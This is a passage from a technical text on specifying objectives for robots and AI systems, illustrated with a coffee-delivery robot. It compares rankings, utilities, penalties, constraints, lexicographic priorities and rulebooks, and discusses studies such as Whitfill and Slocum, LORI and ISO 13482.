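Paul Weng, whose work Zap and colleagues build on, proposed comparing outcomes with a fixed reference point. The designer picks a benchmark, such as the drinks Sam has had this year, and scores each outcome by how often it ranks above a random draw from the benchmark, counting ties as half. If Sam's drinks were 20% cappuccino, 50% black coffee and 30% tea, cappuccino scores 0.9, black coffee 0.55 and tea 0.15. The café then averages 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, which is higher than the machine's 0.55. If Sam's drinks had instead been 20% cappuccino,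 30% black coffee and 50% tea, the scores would be 0.9, 0.65 and 0.25, and the machine would score higher than the café, 0.65 to 0.64.

A reference point turns the ranking into numbers. The two benchmarks are equivalent to setting b at 0.53 and 0.62. Sam's tastes are the same in both cases, but the robot's choice depends on which drinks the office happened to serve.

### How ordinal methods perform in games

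Most experiments with these rules use games and toy control problems. Monte Carlo tree search is an algorithm that simulates many futures from each possible move and favours the moves with the best average result. Researchers have called it cowardly because, in a game where a character has to jump over deadly gaps, a few simulated deaths lower the average for jumping, so the character stands still.

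Joppen and Fürnkranz replaced the average with the probability of beating the other moves. They tested their version and four other programs on seven video games with four computing budgets each, tuning the tree-search programs separately for each of the 28 settings. Their version had an average rank of 1.6, against 2.5 for the standard algorithm, a statistically significant difference. With the largest budget, it won more often than the standard algorithm at *Chase* (87.5% against 80%) but less often at *Boulderchase* (62.5% against 75%).

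The standard algorithm needed numbers, so the researchers assigned the lowest third of the scale to lost games, the middle third to unfinished games and the top third to wins. They say that other numbers would probably have improved the algorithm's results. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking can outperform a hastily chosen numerical scale, which is useful to know because many scales are chosen that way.

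Zap and colleagues tried the same idea in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards it receives. Their ordinal program counts how often each action has led to each grade of reward, and favors the action whose grades most often beat those of the others. They tested it on two standard exercises, balancing a pole on a moving cart and swinging up a jointed arm, and compared it with ordinary learning on the original rewards. They also ran the ordinary program on altered rewards, subtracting the smallest reward from each and dividing by 100. This keeps the rewards in the same order, so it does not affect the ordinal program.

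On the pole task, the simplest ordinal program reached the maximum score sooner than the ordinary one. On the arm task, the ordinary one learned faster at first, but the two ended up about equal. The effect of altering the rewards was clearer in the neural-network versions. After 1,000 attempts at the arm task, the ordinal program and the ordinary program with its original rewards both succeeded nearly every time, but the ordinary program with altered rewards succeeded only about 60% of the time. Dividing every reward by 100 doesn't change which policy is best, so part of this gap probably comes from how learning software handles small numbers rather than from a mistaken objective. Each result is also an average of only five or ten runs.

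### When the tea becomes a scald

A player who dies in a video game loses one attempt. To test the ordinal rules on a worse outcome, suppose a scald replaces the café's tea, so that a loose lid burns Sam's hand on 40% of trips. The scald takes tea's place at the bottom of the ranking, below cappuccino and black coffee. The café's median result is still a cappuccino, and the café still beats the machine 60% of the time, so the robot still goes there under both rules.

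A designer with a numerical scale can put the scald at −10, with cappuccino still at 1 and a cup of tea at 0. The café is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4, so the robot uses the machine for any value of b between 0 and 1. With the first benchmark, the reference-point rule also correctly chooses the machine, but only by 0.01. A scald scores 0, barely below tea's 0.15, so the café scores 0.54 and the machine 0.55. If the café made a cappuccino on 65% of trips, the robot would again choose the café and scald Sam on the other 35%.

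Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that this problem arises in medicine. Given a choice between treating and not treating, their rule accepts a treatment that kills 49% of patients as long as it helps the others. They add a variant that in effect gives survival priority over other objectives. It first compares treatments only by whether patients live or die, drops those with significantly more deaths, and then ranks the rest on the full scale.

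They tested the variant on four simulated treatments:

| Treatment | Result | Average with death at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 80% reach full wellbeing (1), 20% die | 0.8 |
| Very risky | 20% reach full wellbeing, 80% die | 0.2 |
| None | Everyone stays at 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mild | Everyone reaches 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each program made 500 treatment decisions. At the settings that gave the highest wellbeing, the averaging program had about 80 deaths and the plain ordinal program about 84. The staged version had between 2 and 3 deaths at its safest setting. The averaging program did badly because death counted as 0, only 0.6 below no treatment. If the researchers had scored death below −0.5, the risky treatment would have averaged less than 0.7, and the mild one would have scored highest. The plain ordinal program can't be corrected this way because it doesn't give death a numerical score.

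Pairwise beating has another defect, which appears with three or more options. Imagine nine drinks that Sam ranks from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and three kiosks that each serve one of three drinks at random:

- kiosk A: 2, 4 or 9
- kiosk B: 1, 6 or 8
- kiosk C: 3, 5 or 7

A beats B in five of the nine possible pairings, B beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. A robot that always moves to the kiosk more likely to serve the better drink will therefore move between the three forever. Transitivity, the second of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, rules out such cycles. Averaging the probabilities, as Joppen and Fürnkranz do, stops the robot's circling by making all three kiosks tie, but then its choice between two kiosks depends on whether the third is open. A and B tie when all three are open, but A beats B if C closes. Likewise, C beats A if B closes. Joppen and Fürnkranz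 illustrate a similar cycle of three actions and note that a search tree breaks it only by adding a bias.

### The impossibility theorem for ordinal feedback

The café example involves one gamble and one missing number, but a system that acts in many situations lacks many such numbers. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved that no amount of purely ordinal feedback of the usual kind can make up for the missing numbers. They studied language models, which developers commonly train by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. Training improves some answers at the expense of others. In one run, the overall score improved, but 27% of the test prompts ended with a worse score than they started with.

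Suppose two models differ on two prompts, with model 1 giving the better answer to the first and model 2 giving the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Because the developers supply the same comparisons, any training method that uses only comparisons must pick the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

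The same argument applies to robots. Suppose one delivery policy works better in crowded corridors and another in empty ones. Two office managers could agree on this and still want different policies, because one of them cares more about crowded corridors.

A common way to infer the strength of a preference from rankings is to measure how often people choose one answer over the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that this makes fixing an obvious spelling mistake look as important as replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice, because nearly everyone will prefer the better answer in both cases. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is not enough to estimate a frequency.

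Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The training software then gives each answer a score so that the differences between scores match the stated amounts as closely as possible, and selects the model with the highest average score. They prove that this always finds the preferred model if there is enough data to cover every prompt and answer. In their example, fixing a medical error is worth 100 and two stylistic improvements are worth 0.2 each, so the medical fix is chosen even though counting preferences would favor the stylistic improvements two to one.

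Five people gave more than 25,000 such valuations and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer was valued at 6.34, while replacing an adequate definition with a slightly more formal one was valued at 0.13. The researchers then ran a test in which the two models differed on only three prompts, so that people could judge each model as a whole. In 401 trials, training with the valuations selected the model that people preferred 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training with comparisons alone.

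The benefit was smaller in ordinary training, where both methods produced the preferred answer about 51% of the time. Using the valuations gave better results when the researchers weighted each prompt by the amount people had said they would pay (56.7% against 52.8%), but worse results on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%). This is roughly what one would expect from a method that gives more weight to larger mistakes.

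Valuing outcomes in dollars assumes that every extra dollar is worth the same to the person answering. The answers were also hypothetical, since nobody paid. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's valuations by their spread so that someone who names large amounts doesn't dominate the result. This doesn't change any one person's choices, because it only multiplies their utilities by a positive number. When several people's valuations are combined, however, it assumes that everyone's strongest preferences are equally strong. A hospital would have to justify that assumption to its patients.

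The theorem is also limited to comparisons between answers to the same prompt. A person who says "I'd rather have the black coffee than a 70% chance of a cappuccino" is still only making a comparison, but it shows that b is above 0.7. Whitfill and Slocum suggest choices between lotteries as a future source of cardinal data. So an ordinal answer can reveal a magnitude if the question includes a gamble or an exchange between two situations.

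### What a reward function can and cannot express

A designer who knows all the magnitudes still has to put them into a form the robot can use, usually a reward at each step. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received at each step. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences this holds for.

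Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, because the designer can set each step's reward to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the whole history. But the robot would then need to remember that whole history. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. Putting the same event before two possible futures may multiply the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, but may not change that difference in any other way.

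Sam's appetite can easily violate this. Sam normally prefers a cappuccino to tea, but after one cappuccino would rather have tea. No factor from 0 to 1 can reverse a preference like this. The designer can fix the problem by including "Sam has already had a cappuccino" in what the robot observes, which makes the second delivery a different event from the first.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give examples of tasks that no reward on the current state and action can capture. One is "always move in the same direction", where any direction will do. Suppose the coffee robot travels down two corridors, and the office wants it to keep left in both or right in both, so that people know where to walk. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first corridor, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second. The two consistent routes earn L₁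 + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two inconsistent routes earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs have the same total, so at least one inconsistent route must earn at least as much as one of the consistent routes. Again, the remedy is to enlarge the state, here by recording which side the robot kept to in the first corridor.

Abel and colleagues also designed algorithms that take a description of acceptable behaviour and either return a suitable reward function or report that none exists. They tested random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the proportion grew as the policies in a set became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments without having one that works in both. A designer who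 moves the coffee robot from an office to a hospital therefore can't assume that a single reward function will work in both buildings.

Limits on averages can conflict with the independence condition. Suppose the office allows spills on at most 10% of trips. Route A takes six minutes and spills 8% of the time, and route B takes three minutes and spills 12% of the time, so the robot must prefer A. Now suppose a coin is flipped before each trip, and the robot takes its chosen route on heads and uses a machine that never causes spills on tails. The overall spill rates fall to 4% and 6%, both within the limit, so the robot should prefer B because it is faster. Mixing the same alternative into both options has reversed the preference, which the independence condition rules out. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show why a single reward can't always represent such limits.

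In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that a single step-by-step reward can't express most tasks that combine several objectives, most that involve an attitude to risk, or most "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, "always be able to get back to the charger" is a modal requirement. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) works directly with a ranking of gambles over whole courses of events, and identifies cases that designers can't recast as ordinary reinforcement learning.

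These results show that the designer may need a richer state, a separate limit, or preferences over whole trajectories. The results aren't a reason to choose a ranking of outcomes over a numerical scale, because Sam's ranking of drinks can't express the corridor rule or the spill limit either.

### Options that resist comparison

Completeness is hard to satisfy for some choices. A person deciding between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist may find neither better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer should make law the better choice, but often it doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang says such options are *on a par*, which she treats as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

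Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, ask what this would mean for a machine, and suggest that even a choice between delivery routes might be such a case. They agree with Chang that comparison remains possible, since a sufficiently bad job as a lawyer would clearly be worse than a good one as a clarinettist. But they worry that parity isn't transitive. The lawyer's job is on a par with the clarinettist's, and the clarinettist's is on a par with the same lawyer's job at a higher salary, yet the higher-paid lawyer's job is better than the lower-paid one. A program couldn't learn parity by scoring each option. It would need data about pairs of options, which makes the dataset much larger.

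Programming a tie-break doesn't remove the difficulty. If the designer tells the robot always to prefer route P to route R, the robot may later meet a slightly improved R, and the instruction doesn't specify whether it should still choose P. Laitinen and Sahlgren consider having the robot phone its user, which makes it less autonomous, or treat both options as good enough and pick one at random.

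Random picking is probably fine for a single delivery. Over a series of decisions it can go wrong, because a robot that switches freely between options on a par could move from the better lawyer's job to the clarinettist's, and from there to the worse lawyer's job. The designer can prevent this by never letting the robot switch to something worse than an option it has already given up.

Another way to handle doubt is to use a range of numbers. If Sam can say only that b lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the robot goes to the café for every value in the range, so Sam doesn't need to be more precise. If the range is 0.5 to 0.7, the robot has a reason to ask for a more precise value.

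### Grading disability after a stroke

Stroke researchers have faced the same choice between a ranking and a scale. They usually judge treatments with the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). At grade 2 patients can manage their own affairs, at 3 they need some help but can walk alone, at 4 they can't walk without help, and at 5 they are bedridden and need constant care. The grades are clearly in order, but deciding whether losing the ability to walk alone (3 to 4) matters more than losing some independence (2 to 3) requires judging the size of each step.

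The Dutch MR CLEAN trial, published in 2015, treated the grades as a ranking. It tested removing blood clots through an artery in 500 patients and reported that treatment multiplied the odds of a better result by about 1.67. This figure is a common odds ratio, calculated on the assumption that the multiplier is the same wherever one divides the scale into better and worse results.

The DAWN trial, published in 2018, tested clot removal 6 to 24 hours after patients were last known to be well, and attached a utility to each grade:

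| Rankin grade | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility weight | 10 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |

Patients who had the procedure averaged 5.5, and those who didn't averaged 3.4.

The two approaches can disagree, as in the café problem, when one treatment leaves every patient at grade 3 and another leaves 60% at grade 2 and 40% at grade 4. A patient on the second treatment does better than one on the first 60% of the time, and the second treatment also has the better median grade. But its average weight is 0.6 × 7.6 + 0.4 × 3.3 = 5.88, below the first treatment's 6.5. If the weights are rescaled so that grade 2 is 1 and grade 4 is 0, grade 3 is 0.74, well above the 0.6 at which the two treatments would be equal. Grade 3 is that high because the weight drops by only 1.1 when a patient starts to need some help, but by 3.2 when the patient can no longer walk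 alone.

A weakness of the weights is that grades 5 and 6 both count as 0, so a treatment that saved patients from death but left them bedridden would get no credit. Some patients would agree with that, and others would be appalled. An analysis that keeps all seven grades in order counts every such survival as an improvement, but it can't show whether that improvement matters more or less than any other one-grade step.

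### Which one to use

A ranking suffices when the system can predict the result of each option. It also suffices under uncertainty if, for every level of the ranking, one option is at least as likely as the other to reach that level or better. For example, a treatment that makes grade 0 more likely, grade 1 or better more likely, and so on down the scale will score higher under any weights that respect the order. A ranking can't settle the choice between the café and the near coffee machine, because the café is more likely to produce a cappuccino but less likely to produce at least a black coffee.

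When the test fails, the designer needs magnitudes, though often only rough ones. For Sam, the designer only needs to learn whether b is above or below 0.6, which takes one question about a gamble. If the stakes are as low as in a choice of drinks, comparing options by their median result or their probability of beating the alternative is an acceptable shortcut. Neither method is safe when a rare result could be far worse than the others, because neither measures how much worse it is.

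The sepsis adviser needs a numerical scale for most of its decisions, because a treatment that helps most patients slightly may harm a few badly, and a ranking doesn't show how large the benefit and harm are.

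## Fixed limits and priority orders

"Do not hurt anyone" belongs near the top of almost any designer's list of objectives. The designer can write it as a large penalty, as a *hard constraint* (a limit that no gain elsewhere may override), or as the first item in a priority order. The same robot can behave very differently depending on which form the designer chooses.

### A large penalty

Suppose a coffee robot earns 1 point per delivery and loses 1,000 for each collision with a person. Driving faster allows an extra delivery but adds a probability p of a collision. The extra delivery's expected utility is 1 − 1,000p, which is positive whenever p is below 0.001. At 200 such deliveries a day, this scoring permits up to 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 expected collisions a day, or one every five days, although the designer probably intended the penalty to rule out collisions entirely.

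A bigger penalty reduces collisions but can stop the robot from working. To allow only one collision in ten years, at 250 working days a year, or 500,000 such deliveries, the penalty has to be 500,000 points. But even a slow, careful delivery carries some risk of collision. If that risk is 1 in 40,000, each delivery loses 12.5 points on average and earns 1, so the robot never leaves its charging bay. At that risk, any penalty above 40,000 points keeps the robot in its bay.

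The penalty's effect also depends on the other numbers in the reward function. If the office raises the reward for a delivery from 1 point to 3 to speed up service, the robot will accept three times as much risk per delivery, even though the penalty hasn't changed. For this reason, the sepsis adviser's options should exclude any drug that the patient must never receive, instead of including it with a heavy penalty.

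### A limit on average cost

The strictest hard constraint would forbid every plan with any chance of a collision, which leaves only parking. Designers usually limit the expected amount of harm instead. The standard tool is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a second number to each step, a cost C, and a limit d on its expected total:

maximise E[total R] subject to E[total C] ≤ d

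If C is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected total cost is the expected number of collisions.

Suppose the robot can drive slowly, making 160 deliveries a day with 0.004 expected collisions, or fast, making 200 with 0.020. The office limits expected collisions to 0.01 a day, or an average of one every 100 days. Slow driving stays below the limit and fast driving exceeds it, so the best policy mixes them. Driving fast on a fraction f of days gives 0.004 + 0.016f expected collisions a day, which reaches 0.01 at f = 0.375. The robot then averages 175 deliveries a day.

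Constraints and penalties are closely related. Driving fast adds 40 deliveries and 0.016 collisions, or 2,500 deliveries per additional collision. With a penalty of 2,500 per collision, both speeds score 150 (160 − 10 for slow and 200 − 50 for fast). The robot always drives fast if the penalty is smaller and never does if it is larger. Many algorithms for constrained problems search for this balancing penalty automatically, raising it when the constrained quantity is over the limit and lowering it when the quantity is under. A designer who uses a plain penalty chooses its size and finds out the collision rate later, while one who uses a constraint sets the rate and lets the software work out the penalty. Under the constraint, tripling the reward for deliveries would triple the balancing penalty to 7,500 and leave the collision rate at 0.01.

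Most people would find "one collision in 100 days" easier to judge than "2,500 coffees per collision", which is a good reason to prefer the constraint. But the constraint limits only the average risk. On three days in eight the robot drives fast, at twice the permitted risk, and its slower driving on other days doesn't protect someone who visits on a fast day.

The difference matters more in medicine. A program might be required to keep the average probability that treatment damages a patient's kidneys at or below 5%. It could meet this limit by treating 90 patients at a risk of 1% each and 10 patients at 41% each, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. A separate 5% limit for every patient would rule this out, but it might leave some of the ten with no permitted treatment, and the program would have to refer them to the doctor without a recommendation. Limiting each patient's risk also wouldn't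 prevent all harm, because about one in twenty patients treated at a risk of exactly 5% would still have kidney damage.

### First things first, and the parked robot

In a *lexicographic order*, the robot compares plans by the most important objective and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. If avoiding collisions comes first, the robot will not accept any extra collision risk, however many more deliveries it could make. This order is stricter than any finite penalty for collisions. It violates the continuity condition behind utilities, and no single reward function can represent it when both objectives vary continuously.

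If a robot's strict priority order puts collision risk first, it considers its other goals only to break exact ties in that risk, and such ties are rare. Parking in the charging bay has a lower collision risk than any delivery, so the robot parks and never compares deliveries.

The usual repair is *slack*. The designer treats all plans whose expected collisions are within a set distance of the lowest achievable figure as tied, and the robot picks the one with the most deliveries. With a slack of 0.005 a day, parking and slow driving tie on safety, and the robot drives slowly. Here is how the same robot behaves under each version of the rule, if it can change speed only between days:

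| How the designer writes the rule | What the robot does | Deliveries a day | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 | Drives fast | 200 | 50 days |
| Penalty of 50,000 | Stays parked | 0 | No collisions |
| Average of at most 0.01 collisions a day | Drives fast on 3 days in 8 | 175 | 100 days |
| At most 0.01 expected collisions on every day | Drives slowly | 160 | 250 days |
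| Collisions first, no slack | Stays parked | 0 | No collisions |
| Collisions first, slack of 0.005 a day | Drives slowly | 160 | 250 days |

Setting the slack still means deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for coffee, and the designer has to be careful about whether it applies per trip or per day. A slack of 0.0001 collisions per trip could add up to 0.02 collisions a day over 200 trips, four times the daily slack in the table.

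Slack can also make preferences circular. Suppose a robot can choose between a nine-minute route with a collision risk of 2 in a million, a six-minute route with a risk of 8 in a million, and a four-minute route with a risk of 14 in a million. If the slack is 10 in a million, the robot prefers the six-minute route to the nine-minute one, because their risks count as tied and the six-minute route is faster. It prefers the four-minute route to the six-minute one for the same reason. But it prefers the nine-minute route to the four-minute one, because their risks differ by 12 in a million. Measuring slack only from the safest available route prevents this, and the robot takes the six-minute route. However, if the nine-minute route closes, the six-minute route becomes the safest and the four-minute route falls within its slack. The robot then switches to the four-minute route, taking more risk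 because a route it wasn't using has closed.

### Rulebooks for automated vehicles

A self-driving car has to follow many more rules than a coffee robot, and its designers may have no view on how some of them rank. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a partial priority order in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a *rulebook* is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. Some rules outrank others, and some pairs have no ranking. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. If the designer ranks every rule above or below every other, the result is a lexicographic order.

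In one of their examples, a car meets an obstacle in its lane and has four options:

| Trajectory | Blocked? | Too close to the obstacle? | Crosses the lane boundary? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| b | No | Yes | No | Second shortest |
| c | No | No | Yes | Second longest |
| d | No | No | Yes | Longest |

The rule against being blocked comes first and the rule for short paths comes last. The clearance and lane rules come between them, unranked against each other. Options b, c and d therefore all beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter. Neither b nor c beats the other, so the software may choose either. A designer can settle the choice by ranking the two middle rules. The car takes c if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and b if the order is reversed.

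Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of edit never reverse a strict preference already in the rulebook: adding a priority between two rules, adding a new rule below all the others, and merging equally ranked rules into a weighted sum. The third edit lets a designer use weights within a level without overriding any rule above it. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) accordingly distinguishes equally ranked rules from incomparable ones, whose relation nobody has specified.

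Rulebooks have no forbidden outcomes, because sometimes every option is terrible and the car must still choose one. If every option is a collision, a hard constraint against collisions wouldn't help the car choose, and neither would a rule that scores every collision as 1. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone at least slows down. Similarly, their speed-limit rule can measure how long the car was over the limit.

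The ranking itself can still be questionable. In one experiment, the researchers made the planning software register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second with its braking limited. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those a third party caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. The second rulebook therefore led to a faster impact in order to avoid blame, and because the priority is strict, it would do so however large the difference in speed. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't settle such priorities, and that the ones concerning safety and liability belong in regulations that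 follow public debate.

Thresholds prevent these cars from staying parked. The clearance rule in another experiment scores max(0, C₀ − l), where l is the distance to the obstacle and C₀ is the required minimum. Every path with enough clearance scores 0, so the choice among them depends on lower-priority rules. If the score instead improved with every extra centimetre of distance, the clearance rule would override all the rules below it.

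NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules within a limited area of operation. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. Someone has to write and maintain these rules and their priorities before the car drives, as *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) also points out.

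### Inferring priorities from choices

Doctors often have priorities that they have never written down. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a method called LORI that infers both the objectives and their order from pairs of alternatives and a record of which one people preferred. It treats the probability that x is significantly better than y on objective i as

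1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

where rᵢ is the reward for that objective, αᵢ is how consistent the choices are, and εᵢ is the slack. The probability exceeds one half only when the difference in reward exceeds εᵢ. When neither alternative is significantly better, the next objective decides. LORI estimates the slack from the data along with the rewards. Hüyük and colleagues regard a hard constraint as a special case of a priority order, in which the second goal counts only when all the constraints are met.

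A test of LORI used simulated chemotherapy. At each step, a program either treats the patient or waits. Treatment shrinks the tumour but reduces the white blood cells that fight infection. In the simulation's equations, ignoring random variation, one treatment reduces tumour volume from 30 to about 26 and the white-cell count from 8 to 4.8. The assumed priority is first to keep the average white-cell count above 5, then to minimise the average tumour volume.

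The researchers simulated 1,000 courses of treatment by clinicians who followed the best policy half the time and acted at random otherwise. They then generated 1,000 comparisons between courses, with some errors. On new comparisons, LORI predicted the preferred course 92.4% of the time, compared with 89.1% for a method that fits a single reward function to the same data. Under the assumed priorities, courses from a policy trained on LORI's rewards were preferred to the clinicians' courses 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the single-reward policy and 75.1% for the best possible policy.

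The test favoured LORI, because the researchers generated the preferences from the kind of priority order it is designed to find. LORI's advantage shrank when they generated the preferences from a single reward function instead. No real clinicians took part, and each result averages only five runs. When Hüyük and colleagues compared LORI's policy directly with the single-reward one, LORI's courses were preferred 68.9% of the time, but with a margin of 15 percentage points either way.

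The wording of the limit also matters in the chemotherapy objective. A patient whose count is 8 for the first half of treatment and 2 for the second averages 5, which meets the threshold despite a long period of danger. A strict priority order, in contrast, can be too cautious. Since counts vary at random, nearly every dose adds at least a tiny chance of missing the threshold, so a program with no slack would withhold treatment for the same reason that the coffee robot stays parked.

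Hüyük and colleagues applied LORI to records of American liver transplants in 2019, covering 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. They compared need, based on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, with benefit, the extra days of life the organ would give. The single reward function traded them at a constant rate, with a day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit could always outweigh need. LORI put need first, with a slack of about 65 days. If one patient's need was greater by more than that, no difference in benefit could outweigh it. This fits the American system, which offers organs to the sickest patients first and lets their doctors decline. LORI describes the priorities behind past allocations, though, and a hospital that used them in a program would still have to decide whether they were right.

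### Hard and soft constraints at home

Household robots also need both firm limits and flexible preferences. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cleaning robot. Picking up every small object from the floor is a hard constraint. The order of picking them up and where to store them are soft constraints, which a user would like the robot to satisfy but can live without. The method learns only the soft constraints and assumes that the designer has already supplied the hard ones.

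The test used a simulated robot setting a table in a kitchen. The unknown preferences were whether to leave cupboards and drawers open or closed, how many of them to use, and which part of the task to do first. A simulated user compared ten pairs of trajectories, and a neural network then had to identify all three preferences.

When users always chose in line with their preferences, the best network identified all three correctly 72% of the time. A simple program that picked at random among the preferences consistent with every answer did better, at 90%. With a typical amount of inconsistency in the answers, that program fell to 7%, and the best network was right 22% of the time. The study treated all three preferences as equally important, so it didn't test whether a robot could learn to trade them off.

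An error rate like that is tolerable for cupboard doors, since the robot can ask again, but not for a limit on contact with people, so the designer has a strong reason to write hard constraints by hand. Some limits come from what the robot can physically do, not from anyone's preferences. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) warns that a robot that learns preferences without regard to physical limits will make unrealistic plans. Its method uses a language model that receives written feedback about both preferences and physical limits.

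### What ISO 13482 fixes

The main standard from which a designer might copy safety limits is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (International Organization for Standardization, 2014). It covers non-medical personal care robots, including "mobile servant robots" that travel around and handle objects for people. It seems to cover a drinks robot, even one that works in a hospital, as long as the robot isn't a medical device.

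The 20 km/h figure in ISO 13482 marks where the standard stops applying. It is not a speed limit, and a robot travelling at 19 km/h through an office could be very dangerous. The standard defines the safety-related speed limit as the highest speed that a point on the robot may reach "without creating an unacceptable risk", and defines the force limit in the same way. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on the application and the intended use. Allowed contact is any touching that the manufacturer permits.

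The standard's firm requirements on risk concern the process a manufacturer must follow. The manufacturer must identify the hazards, including wrong decisions by the robot and people jumping out in front of it, and estimate the risk from each. After adding protective measures, the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the robot can be made to slow down when someone enters one zone around it and stop when someone enters another. ISO's *Robotics* application guidelines give worked risk assessments for low-risk and high-risk servant robots.

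The standard leaves so much open partly because data was lacking. It says that no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed when it was published. ISO confirmed the edition in 2020 and has since marked it for revision. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), adds clauses on robots that use lifts, as Hyundai's does, but still defines a hazardous speed as one that creates an unacceptable risk. The coffee robot's designer therefore has to choose and defend a figure, such as 0.01 expected collisions a day, and specify how hard a bump has to be to count as a collision.

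## Finding out how people trade one outcome against another

Even with a limit on collisions, the coffee robot has to choose between a quick delivery that may spill and a slower one that won't. To choose well, it needs to know how many minutes of waiting are as bad as a spill. *Elicitation* means finding out such preferences, either by asking people or by watching what they choose. Some methods require people to state numbers, while others require nothing beyond their usual activities.

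### Asking for the weights directly

A designer could ask "How important is speed, out of 100?", but the answer will depend on whether the person imagines a wait of five minutes or fifty. *Swing weights* avoid this by attaching each number to a stated change. Sam imagines the worst delivery the robot might make, with a 20-minute wait, a spill and the wrong drink. Sam gives 100 points to the improvement that would matter most, then scores the others against it:

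- the right drink instead of the wrong one: 100
- a wait of 4 minutes instead of 20: 80
- no spill: 60

Each minute of waiting is worth 80 ÷ 16 = 5 points, so a spill is as bad as 60 ÷ 5 = 12 minutes of waiting. But Sam has to take the range of waits into account when answering. If the worst wait were 36 minutes and Sam still answered 80, each minute would be worth 2.5 points and a spill would be as bad as 24 minutes.

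People also often give different weights when asked twice. In *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (2025), Moolla, Schneider and colleagues asked 220 German adults to weigh nine aspects of health and wellbeing, such as pain and loneliness, and repeated the survey two weeks later. Only 42% ranked the same aspect first both times. Across the whole sample, the two sets of weights agreed poorly for five aspects and moderately for the other four. The researchers had excluded people who gave more than two illogical answers, so the true consistency may be lower. But the group's average values hardly changed, because individual inconsistencies cancelled out. The method therefore seems usable for estimating what a population wants, but a robot that serves one person shouldn't rely on weights that person gave only once.

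It may help to show people the results as they adjust the weights. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, built interfaces in which an operator tells a robot how much priority to give to travelling "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely". The software first finds the *Pareto-optimal* routes, which are those that no other route beats on every objective. In the palette design, each adverb has a colour, and the operator blends them by dragging the colours together. A second design has three sliders that always add up to 100. In a third, the prism, the operator points to a spot on a coloured triangle. The map then highlights the matching route. For comparison, a fourth design lets operators draw their own route by placing waypoints.

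To find the match, the software scores each route from 0 to 1 on each objective. It treats the scores and the operator's blend as two arrows, and picks the route whose arrow points in the most similar direction (the highest *cosine similarity*). This can give a different answer from adding up weighted scores. Suppose the operator asks for half "quickly", half "safely" and no "stealthily":

| Route | Quick | Stealthy | Safe | Weighted sum | Cosine similarity |
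|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
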